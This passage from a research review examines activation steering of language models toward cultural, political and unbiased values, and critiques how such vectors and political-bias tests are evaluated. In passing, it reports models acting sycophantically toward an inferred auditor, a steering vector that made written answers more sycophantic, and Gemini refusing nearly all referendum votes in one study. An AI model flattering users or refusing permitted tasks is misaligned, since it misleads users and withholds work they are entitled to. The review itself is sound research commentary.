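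The dilemmas may not measure the same values as the survey. The researchers gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. Survey answers were significantly related to choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten topics, but for trust the correlation was negative. The correlation was strongest for the importance of God, at 0.65. The traditional-secular axis therefore includes religious belief, and steering along it may be the best available evidence that a vector can make a model more or less religious. But the same vector also covers abortion, national pride and authority, so its effect on religion alone is hard to isolate.

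The two axes weren't independent either. Dang and colleagues measured the off-target effect as a ratio:

E = (movement along the other axis) / (movement along the intended axis)

An E of 0 would mean perfect control. With the vector alone, E was between 0.72 and 0.81, so steering that moved a model 10 units toward secular values also moved it 7 or 8 units along the other axis. Adding a prompt reduced E to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen.

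Dang and colleagues reply that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.47. That explains part of the overlap. But if the axes have comparable scales, that correlation predicts a side effect a little under half the size of the intended shift, and the vectors caused one about three-quarters the size. Some former communist countries are also quite secular but put security ahead of self-expression. Steering a model toward secular values would tend to move it away from that combination.

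Steering also made the models somewhat worse at answering general knowledge questions. Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.4% with the vector alone, and to 53.0% with the vector and a prompt together.

### Two weaker results

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used steering in a competition on cultural knowledge, with questions such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, was far larger than Dang's. It answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came seventh out of 17 teams, but most of that score came from the model itself and a prompt that named the region. In later tests, steering raised accuracy by under 0.5 percentage points on average and by at most 1.5 points for any one region, and it lowered accuracy for some regions.

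Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect, so the steering vectors did carry some relevant information, but they didn't reliably help. One reason may be that each was built from the difference between sentences in one language and sentences in all the others. Mexico and Ecuador therefore shared a Spanish vector, which can't help a model tell their customs apart. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their method confuses language with culture. The result also doesn't contradict Dang's, because knowing what people in a country do is different from sharing their values.

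Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, did test values, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They compared models with people in 20 countries on six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or the many over the few. Their score is the distance between the model's six numbers and the country's, so lower is better. These are the results for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters:

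| Method | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.454 |
| One prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Prompts for several personas, combined | 0.364 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.346 |

Steering beat the single prompt but closed only about 5% of the distance, while the personas closed about 20%. The researchers' own method also uses personas, three for different age groups and one for the whole country. It adjusts the model's scores for the possible answers without changing its activations.

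Dao-Sy and colleagues also ran a test that casts doubt on all such gains. When they gave their method the profile of the wrong country, the distance in a 7-billion-parameter model rose by at most 0.003, compared with the method's total reduction of about 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with the particular country. Part of it came from making the model's answers less extreme, which this score rewards. Dang's vectors need the same check, to see whether a prompt and steering strength chosen for India bring a model closer to India than those chosen for Mexico do.

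### Why a national vector risks stereotyping

Steering a model toward "Indian values" requires a target, and Dang and colleagues used the national average, which hides disagreement within a country. If half of a country strongly supports abortion and the other half strongly opposes it, the average is the same as in a country where everyone is undecided. This method would steer the model the same way for a devout farmer and a secular student from the same country.

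A profile made of typical answers also describes very few people. Suppose 60% of a country gives the typical answer to each of ten questions, and the answers are unrelated. Only 0.6% would then give all ten. Real answers are related, so the true share would be higher, but someone like Aarav would still be unusual.

Mistakes in a national profile affect everyone it is supposed to represent. Dang's prompts describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy". People in both countries usually report high happiness in international surveys, so the researchers may have read the scale backward.

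Dang and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call national averages coarse, warn that these averages can overlook subcultures and individuals, and advise against using their vectors without human oversight. Their design also partly answers the objection, though they don't stress this, because the vectors represent values, and nationality comes in only through the prompt and the choice of strength. A user could use the same vectors to steer a model toward their own values instead of their country's.

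Dao-Sy and colleagues try to account for disagreement among their four personas. Their method makes a smaller final adjustment when two runs of its search for a compromise give different results, which happens more often when the personas are far apart. In practice, this adjustment was typically 1% or less of the personas' average preference. In just over half of the dilemmas, the method's scoring allowed for at least one persona to end up worse off. The researchers say a system should use a person's stated preferences when it has them, and should never infer someone's values from their nationality.

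Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that steering by group assumes everyone in the group is alike, and they steer toward each person's values instead. They used 152 Americans' answers to a 57-question survey about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for others. For each request for advice, their system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person and steered Llama 3.1 8B toward them. An AI rater then scored the values in the answer, and the researchers calculated how well the order of those scores matched the person's own priorities.

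Without personalization, the correlation was 0.131. Telling the model the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity raised it only to 0.133. Steering vectors for the two values raised it to 0.336, and a prompt naming the values raised it to 0.372. Using both the vectors and the prompt raised it to 0.478. Adding group membership barely improved the match to a person's values, at least among Americans. The study didn't test nationality.

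The improvement came with a drop in reasoning quality, from an average score of 4.0 out of 5 to 3.5 with the vectors and 3.2 with the vectors and the prompt. Personal values such as power and achievement were also harder to steer toward than social ones such as care for others, so the method works better for some people than for others. It also requires each user to fill in a long survey, but a company that wants to localize a model may know only its users' country.

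## Do these vectors really measure political stance?

A steering vector can shift a model's answers as intended without representing what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. For a political-stance vector, that concept is a position on political questions, such as whether to raise a tax or restrict abortion. Three questions make this easier to check:

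- Does the vector track stance, or something that often comes with it, such as a party's way of writing, the names of well-known politicians or a habit of agreeing?
- Does it still work on tasks unlike the ones that produced it?
- Do different tests of a model's politics agree with each other?

The last question matters because researchers judge a vector by its effect on a test, and a good result on an unsound test is weak evidence that the vector measures political stance.

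Earlier results are mixed on whether the vectors track political stance. The direction that Kim and colleagues learned from politicians also predicted the slant of news outlets, so it captures more than a list of lawmakers. But the partisan score in *The Neutral Mask* rose partly because of numbered points and formal wording.

### Meaning or letter?

The clearest case of a vector working for the wrong reason comes from research on social norms. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used NormBank, a dataset that labels behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. The label also depends on the circumstances, so two descriptions can share a setting and behavior but have different labels.

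The researchers gave these descriptions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always with the same options: A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activation just before the answer and averaged the differences between descriptions with different labels. This gave them vectors pointing, for example, from taboo toward expected. On new descriptions in the same format, the vectors strongly raised the score of the intended answer.

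That result has two possible explanations. The vector might make the model judge the behavior as expected, or it might just make the letter C more likely. To tell them apart, the researchers kept the vector, the layer and the steering strength fixed and changed only which letter stood for which label. They then calculated two effects:

letter effect = change in (score of the target's original letter − score of the starting label's original letter)

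meaning effect = change in (score of the target's current letter − score of the starting label's current letter)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the two effects are the same by definition.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
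| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in all five remappings. In the remapping with a letter effect of 3.00 and a meaning effect of −0.33, steering multiplied the odds of the old target letter over the old starting letter by about 20 and reduced the odds of the intended meaning by more than a quarter.

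The vectors probably also carried some meaning. If they had tracked only letters and left the third letter midway between the other two, the meaning effect in that remapping would have been about −1.50.

The order of the options on the page didn't explain the letter effect. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so the vectors tracked something like "the third option name" as well as the letter C itself. When the researchers took the activation at the end of the description, before the model had read the options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

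Halfway through the layers, meaning had a slightly larger effect than letters on average, but three-quarters of the way through, letters had the larger effect. At that depth, a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this component didn't make the rest of the vector track meaning any better.

On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect in all five remappings. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger overall, but the meaning effect was larger for the Qwen model. The fault is therefore common, but it doesn't occur in every dataset or model.

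Two differences might explain the reversal. With Social Chemistry, the researchers steered middle layers instead of the late ones they steered with NormBank. They also compared different actions, which may contrast more in meaning than NormBank's examples of the same behavior under different circumstances. Political steering usually works best in the middle layers, so it may be less prone to this fault than the NormBank figures suggest.

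### A political example

Gao and colleagues didn't test political questions, so applying their result to politics is an inference. Suppose a researcher builds a "left-wing" vector from statements such as "Taxes on the rich should rise", with A for agree and B for disagree. If the left-wing answer is always to agree, it is also always A. The vector could then represent a left-wing stance, the letter A or agreement, and the original questionnaire couldn't distinguish them. Changing the question does:

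| Question | Answer if the vector tracks left-wing stance | Answer if it tracks the letter A | Answer if it tracks agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taxes on the rich should rise." A = agree, B = disagree | A | A | A |
| The same statement, with A = disagree, B = agree | B | A | B |
| "Taxes on the rich should not rise." A = agree, B = disagree | B | A | A |

Swapping the letters exposes a letter vector but not an agreement vector. To find the latter, the researcher also has to reverse the statement.

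The risk that a vector picks up a preference for an option letter is greatest when researchers both build and test it with lettered answers, as Kabir and colleagues did for political questions and Dang and colleagues did for cultural dilemmas. The risk is smaller if each side's answer is A about half the time. Free text, such as tweets or politicians' statements, has no option letters for a vector to pick up. Changing the steering method offers less protection. Gao and colleagues found the same preference for letters when they used lettered answers to build a version of Inference-Time Intervention, the method that Kim and colleagues adapted.

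A vector can also affect a model's questionnaire answers and its ordinary writing differently. Gao and colleagues retested Panickssery's published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing option in A/B questions but didn't increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score of the sycophantic option, yet made written answers clearly more sycophantic. A political vector could similarly shift a model's questionnaire score without changing its essays, or the reverse.

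### Carrying a direction over to new tasks

In a paper at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, Zhang tested this for politics with the judging, voting and rewriting tasks described earlier. Zhang concluded that the directions carried over well to detecting bias but less well to voting.

In bias detection, Llama-2 and usually Qwen 2.5 labeled more statements liberal when steered right and more conservative when steered left, while Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. In Llama-2, the absolute correlation between steering strength and the average label ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the number of steered heads. Each correlation was calculated from averages at only seven steering strengths, so a value near 1 indicates a steady trend but not necessarily a large shift.

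Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 treats its own position and the slant it perceives in a text as the same thing. But Zhang had predicted the pattern seen in Llama-2, so the Llama 3.1 result counts against the prediction. If a shift in either direction counts as successful transfer, only no shift at all could count as failure. A simpler explanation for the Llama 3.1 result, similar to the letter effect, is that steering the model left may just make the word "liberal" more likely. Replacing the labels with arbitrary codes would test this.

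The weak effect on votes is hard to interpret because the persona in each prompt may already have determined the answer. Zhang also suggests that voting may depend on other directions, such as those for social identity. Repeating the test without personas would help distinguish these explanations.

Steering left also had less effect than steering right in bias detection, and steering right did more damage to fluency in rewriting. Equal strengths in opposite directions, such as 20 and −20, therefore don't place a model equally far from the political center.

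### Emotions and a German voter questionnaire

A vector with no political purpose can also change political answers. The evidence comes from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool for German voters. As *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how well their official positions match the user's answers. People used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election.

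In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave the questionnaire to three models while steering them with emotion vectors. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed individual answers to the left and negative ones to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Someone who looked only at the answers might have mistaken an emotion vector for a political one, and the ranking alone would not have revealed the shift.

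The other two models barely responded to steering. Qwen 2.5 7B stuck to one answer for 89% of the statements, and Gemma 2 9B did so for 95%. A questionnaire is a poor way to detect steering when so few answers can change, and a null result doesn't show that the vector has no political effect on the model's writing.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for moral reasoning, contrasting duties with consequences. In Mistral, it had the intended effect on a test of moral reasoning but didn't affect either of the political tests. So not every vector changes the results of the political tests, which makes the effect of the emotion vectors more informative. A study of a political-stance vector could use both emotion and moral-reasoning vectors as controls.

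### A fixed probe in a changing context

Anyone using a probe also assumes that the model represents a concept the same way in every conversation. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that a one-sentence political persona can change those representations. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, including liberal–conservative and good–bad.

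Without a persona, the positions of more than 9,000 common words on the liberal–conservative axis were almost uncorrelated with their positions on the good–bad axis (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" with the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" with the conservative persona (0.79). Of all the axes, the liberal–conservative one changed most in how it related to the others. Similar changes appeared in seven more models with up to 70 billion parameters.

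The researchers then trained probes for truth and morality on models without a persona and applied the same probes to models with a persona. The probes stayed accurate on nearly all uncontroversial statements, but their readings on contested moral questions depended on the persona. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the three probes' median probabilities that the action was acceptable ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

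Kozlowski and colleagues didn't run this test with a fixed political probe, but a similar problem is reasonable to expect given how much the liberal–conservative axis changed. A probe trained on plain text might give different readings for the same sentence after a system prompt assigns the model a role.

Steering may have the same problem. When the researchers pushed the model along one axis, the side effects on other axes matched the arrangement of the axes under the current persona better than under the opposite persona. A push toward "liberal" could therefore make the model's judgments more favorable in one conversation and less favorable in another. This might help explain Zhang's odd voting results, which came from combining a persona prompt with a vector built from other prompts.

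### The case against the Political Compass Test

Evaluating a vector requires a good test of political stance, and many researchers rely on the Political Compass Test. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that used it on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the test's four options, none of which is neutral.

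The researchers first tested ten models without forcing them to choose an option. The most compliant model chose one for 75.8% of the statements, and four models never did. In a sample of 100 answers that didn't fit the format, 63 argued for both sides and only six were refusals. Compliance also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. Llama 2 models complied when told to answer only with the label, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

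Next they changed the question's wording, asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement. Its score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

Finally, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. On the economic axis, about two-thirds of the changes were to the right.

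This one-sided switching suggests that part of the score reflects a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements, to disagree in opinion pieces, or both. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added open-text questions to its tests because multiple-choice answers may be biased toward agreement.

These were models from 2023, but later work supports much of the criticism. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores, but political texts had no different effect from neutral ones. They found similar problems with 8values, the quiz Hu and colleagues took their four axes from. *Navigating the digital spectrum* concludes that a single run of the Political Compass Test is unreliable, especially on the economic axis, which depends on only 18 questions. It recommends averaging over many wordings, languages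 and answer formats.

The test still has some value. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier research that found a lean in the same direction using different questionnaires. In Röttger's experiment with paraphrased questions, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time. The test may therefore show which side a model is generally on, even though its exact position is unreliable. A small shift on the compass after steering is convincing only if it is larger than the variation caused by wording.

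### Does forced choice create the left lean?

*The Neutral Mask* argues that a questionnaire may score a model as progressive even if the model would give a balanced answer when free to do so. A model that has to agree or disagree can't answer "there are arguments on both sides", and its default choices may happen to match the positions scored as progressive. In the study, the aligned Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text for open-ended political prompts.

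A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three sets of political questions to six leading models, changing only how the asker described themselves. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that standard audits partly measure how a model accommodates the person it seems to be talking to. Its answers to an ordinary questionnaire prompt, with no stated identity, may therefore not reflect a fixed position.

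The strongest evidence against the forced-choice explanation comes from open-ended writing. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 issues with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about". They used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models and classified each response as for, against or neutral. The prompts named the issues in neutral terms and didn't ask for an opinion.

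Every model took a consistent position, which could be neutral, on at least 70% of the issues. Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed balanced in *The Neutral Mask*, wrote mostly favorable texts on 57 issues, mostly unfavorable texts on 43 and mostly neutral texts on 55. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. But the models also consistently favored contested causes such as gender-inclusive language.

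For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support, the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 away from Republicans. The website's users were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. But the models showed this lean in ordinary writing, so it can't have come from forcing them to choose an answer.

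A Swiss comparison suggests that a question's subject matters as well as its format. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire of policy proposals with four possible answers. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 real referendums, using the government's official summaries. Gemini refused nearly all the votes in the main test, which left eight models.

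On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Center party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Center party 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict whether its votes were closer to the left or the right, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Both tests forced a choice, and the one with only two options produced the less left-wing result, so forced choice alone can't explain the left lean. Barmettler prefers the explanation that models may support progressive principles but become cautious about specific changes to the law. Such caution fits the votes of Grok and Mistral, which rejected 94% and 83% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A party that often opposes change would appear to match such a model even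 if they had little else in common.

The left lean therefore appears in several kinds of test, including open-ended writing, but its size varies by task and it doesn't appear in every one. A vector that moves a model's questionnaire score to zero may still leave a lean in its articles or votes.

### Using AI models as raters

Open-ended tests produce too much text for people to read, so researchers usually have another model rate it. These ratings are often close to human ones. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' ratings of 250 news segments with human ratings. The three proprietary models' ratings accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings, and the two open-weight models' ratings accounted for about 75%.

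Political stance is easier to judge with coarse categories than with fine ones. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, GPT-4 matched human labels of agree, disagree or neither in 99% to 100% of cases. IssueBench used a finer scale that separated texts only on one side from texts mostly on one side. Its best rater scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when the researchers merged those categories. The rater almost never confused support with opposition.

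High overall agreement between raters can hide problems on particular issues. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on how to classify 93.9% of 27,828 answers, and their stance scores correlated at 0.92. On the gun control question, the correlation was only 0.40. This could reflect real disagreement, but correlations can also be low when nearly all the answers take similar positions. On climate change, the raters most often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position.

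Raters can also agree and share the same bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three AI raters on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, which clearly separated the texts but put the balanced one mildly on the left. The three raters gave the balanced text similar scores, but with only one such text, it's hard to tell whether the raters or the text leaned left.

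A constant error of this kind cancels out when researchers compare steered and unsteered text, so it does little harm there. It matters much more when they want to know whether a text is neutral. Zhang also found that steering a model can change how it judges other people's politics. A rater with its own slant may make similar errors, so researchers shouldn't have the steered model grade itself.

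Human checks of AI ratings need to cover the conditions under study. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's for essays by Llama, but not for those by Mistral and Vicuna. Gao and colleagues had people rate 180 answers from every combination of model, behavior and steering strength, without knowing the AI raters' scores. The human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.93.

### Checks for a sound study

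The evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. To claim only that a vector raises a questionnaire score, researchers need to show that it does so more than random vectors of the same length. To call it a political-stance vector, they would need most of these checks:

- **Fix the vector first.** Choose the layer, the steering strength and the expected direction of each effect before running the final test.
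- **Separate stance from format.** Swap the answer letters, reorder the options and word each statement both ways. Report the effects on stance, letters and agreement separately.
- **Change the source of the contrast.** Build a second vector from free text, or from activations recorded before the model reads the answer options, and see whether it has the same effect.
- **Hold out whole topics and groups of people.** A vector built from texts on taxes and immigration by one set of politicians should be tested on other topics and other speakers, including text with no names or party labels.
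- **Vary the context.** Repeat the test with different personas, stated identities of the user and, if the vector is for use abroad, languages.
- **Add non-political controls.** Check whether vectors for emotion, formality or length move the political score, and whether the political vector changes answers that have nothing to do with politics.
- **Use more than one kind of test.** Combine a questionnaire in many wordings with open-ended writing and specific policy decisions. Report how many answers never change, so that readers can tell a weak vector from an insensitive test.
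- **Check the raters.** Use at least two AI raters from different developers and include several texts that people from both sides consider balanced. Have people rate a sample from every topic and steering strength without knowing which texts were steered.

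## Can steering remove bias?

Steering can lower a model's score on a test of bias, but usually only by a little, and it often makes another score worse. Most researchers who try to reduce bias target stereotypes about groups such as women, Muslims or old people, and a few target a political lean. Hardly anyone defends the stereotypes, but people disagree about which political answers would be neutral.

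### Choosing where zero lies

One method is ablation, which sets each activation's component along a "bias" direction to zero. Zero isn't necessarily neutral, which may be one reason the answers from Tam's ablated model still favored one side on healthcare.

Researchers can aim for a different point. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average activation for a set of reference texts, then

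h′ = h − (h·u)u + (m·u)u

takes out the activation's own reading and puts in the average reading of the reference texts. In the earlier toy example, the right-leaning average was (0, 1, 5), the left-leaning average was (2, 1, 3), and plain ablation sent both to (2.5, 1, 2.5). If m is the point halfway between them, both sides land on (1, 1, 4). If m is the left-leaning average, both sides land on (2, 1, 3), and nothing in the formula signals a problem. Whoever picks the reference texts picks the neutral point.

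Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tried both versions on stereotypes in three small models. The ratio of improvement to side effects was between 5.2 and 6.9 when they set the reading to zero, and between 2.0 and 4.2 when they moved it to a reference average. But they applied the first version to every layer and the second to only one, so the choice of zero may not explain the difference.

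The other recipe pushes the activation toward a neutral pole. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, used 70 neutral sentences, such as "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", and 70 biased ones, such as "Women are too emotional to be CEOs". The steering vector is

v = (mean activation for neutral sentences) − (mean activation for biased sentences)

Here the choice of neutral sentences determines the zero point. The two examples also differ in more than stereotyping, since one describes a single event and the other makes a claim about a whole group. The vector may therefore partly push the model away from talking about groups.

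Adding v also shifts every activation by the same amount. At a strength of 1, an activation at the biased average moves to the neutral average, but one already at the neutral average moves the same distance past it. Ablation avoids this because it removes more from activations that lie further along the direction.

Dubey's results provide little evidence about how well steering works. A probe perfectly separated the two kinds of sentence at the chosen layer of GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, but the published evidence for steering is three completions. Given the prompt "Men should always be the ones who", the steered model wrote that men should start an argument and that women "should always allow the men" to start it.

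### Anthropic's 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company has long since replaced. It covered 29 of the model's millions of sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "political neutrality". The researchers measured stereotyping with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. Many of the questions don't contain the answer in their text, so a model should choose "unknown" instead of guessing from a stereotype.

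The researchers tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on two tests of general and medical knowledge held up fairly well for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply.

Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, gives an example of the decline. The prompt asked Claude to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude gave six endings, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. With the gender-bias feature at 5, it gave only one ending, "she answered politely", and added that nursing has historically been a female field. At 12, it dropped the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

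Even inside the usable range, a feature labeled as awareness of gender bias made the answer more stereotyped. On BBQ, turning this feature up from −5 to 5 also raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, which need not match its effect on the output.

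Features for balance did better. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, with larger drops for age (17%) and disability (7%), and didn't reduce accuracy on BBQ. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also lowered the scores in all nine categories, but it slightly reduced accuracy. It may have made Claude answer "unknown" more often, which would help on questions where that is correct but hurt on those where the text contains the answer.

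For politics, the researchers counted how often Claude chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration option. The table shows how much this changed, apparently in percentage points, as they turned each feature up from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |
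| Immigrants taking jobs | – | +3.9 |

Steering with the pro-life feature affected immigration answers over five times as much as steering with the feature about immigrants. If opinions on abortion and immigration go together in the text Claude learned from, making its answers on one more conservative should do the same to the other. This is still an off-target effect for someone who wants to change only the answers on abortion.

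### Did the neutrality feature make Claude neutral?

The "political neutrality" feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic notes that 50% indicates neutrality, which would mean the feature corrected a liberal lean. The 24-point rise in anti-immigration answers would also fit this interpretation if Claude had been choosing them less than half the time.

The same numbers are also consistent with a push to the right, since turning up "neutrality" produced more conservative answers and fewer liberal ones on both issues. Someone who thought the original answers were fair, or who wanted Claude to avoid taking a position, could reasonably call this a new bias.

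A further test could show whether the neutrality feature corrects a lean or pushes answers to the right. The researchers could first use the pro-life feature to raise the share of anti-abortion answers to, say, 80%, and then add the neutrality feature. The share should fall toward 50% if the neutrality feature corrects a lean, and stay high or rise if it pushes answers to the right. Anthropic's published results don't include such a test.

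Even a fall to 50% wouldn't show that steering had removed the bias, because a model that picks between two options at random also scores 50%. A feature that made Claude less decisive would make it look neutral on this measure and less biased on BBQ. Whether 50% is neutral also depends on the questions. If most of the anti-abortion options are strict, a person with moderate views would choose them less than half the time.

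Prompting a model to take a middle position does not always produce an even split in its answers. In Durmus's comparison of steering with prompting, Claude chose the anti-immigration option 24.2% of the time when told to hold a balanced view on immigration, and the anti-abortion option 46.5% of the time when told to have mixed feelings about abortion.

Prompts had off-target effects as well. These are the results for prompts that mentioned only abortion:

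| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

The strong prompt for abortion rights produced more than twice as many anti-immigration answers as the milder one, which no ordinary link between the two opinions would explain. Anthropic concluded from this small comparison that prompting and feature steering were about equally precise. The study was also limited because the researchers drew only ten answers per question, which made the results noisy, and steered Claude while it read the question as well as while it answered.

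### Two political scores near zero

Nadeem and colleagues tried to remove a political lean from Mistral and DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters. They built vectors from opposing versions of the Political Compass statements at five layers, from 8 to 24. One method used each vector at its own layer. The other averaged the five vectors, giving more weight to those that separated the two sides well, and added the result at all five layers at once.

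Their main measure of bias relies on word lists:

score = (P − N) / (P + N)

P and N are the numbers of words in an answer that come from each of two opposing lists. On economics, the left-wing list includes "exploitation", "redistribute" and "regulation", and the right-wing list includes "free market", "growth" and "innovation". Each use of "regulation" therefore counts as left-wing, even in an essay that attacks regulation. An answer with no listed words scores zero, which counts as neutral even if the answer is off topic.

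At the best strength, the averaged vector reduced measured social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%. The single-layer vectors did the reverse, with a reduction of up to 30% on economics and little on social questions. The most striking results are the scores in Urdu:

| Model | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
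| DeepSeek | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

All four scores ended up closer to zero, but it is unclear what they measure. They can't come from the word lists, because that formula only gives scores between −1 and 1. They may come from a separate classifier that rated how strongly each answer agreed or disagreed with its statement. Two economic scores of exactly zero are also hard to reconcile with the reduction of at most 30% reported elsewhere in the paper.

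Another puzzle is why Mistral's scores fell while DeepSeek's rose. Nadeem's example treats the left as the positive end of the vector, and the paper gives a single strength of 1 for all the experiments, so steering should have pushed both models the same way. The researchers may have reversed the vector for one model without saying so. Or steering may have made the answers vaguer, which would move any measure of agreement toward zero, whether it started out positive or negative.

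Nadeem and colleagues say that word lists can miss subtle bias and that human evaluation is still needed. They also warn that steering could suppress legitimate political views, especially in languages with little training data. Their scores are consistent with successful debiasing, but to conclude that the lean was gone, a reader would need to see that the steered answers still took clear positions or set out both sides.

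### Less bias on one test, more on another

The gender feature that raised Claude's age bias was one case among 29. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects systematically in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession, but not politics. They tried to reduce one kind of stereotype at a time and measured all four each time.

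They used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a context and three possible next sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotype is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotype is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated sentence is "Dogs have funny tails". The stereotype score S is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype. The coherence score L is the percentage on which it prefers at least one of those two to the unrelated sentence. The overall score combines them:

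overall = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

On this test, zero bias is S = 50, where a model prefers stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often. A model can become less stereotyped and still get a lower overall score if L falls too. For example, a model with L = 90 and S = 60 has an overall score of 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 78, the overall score falls to 70.2.

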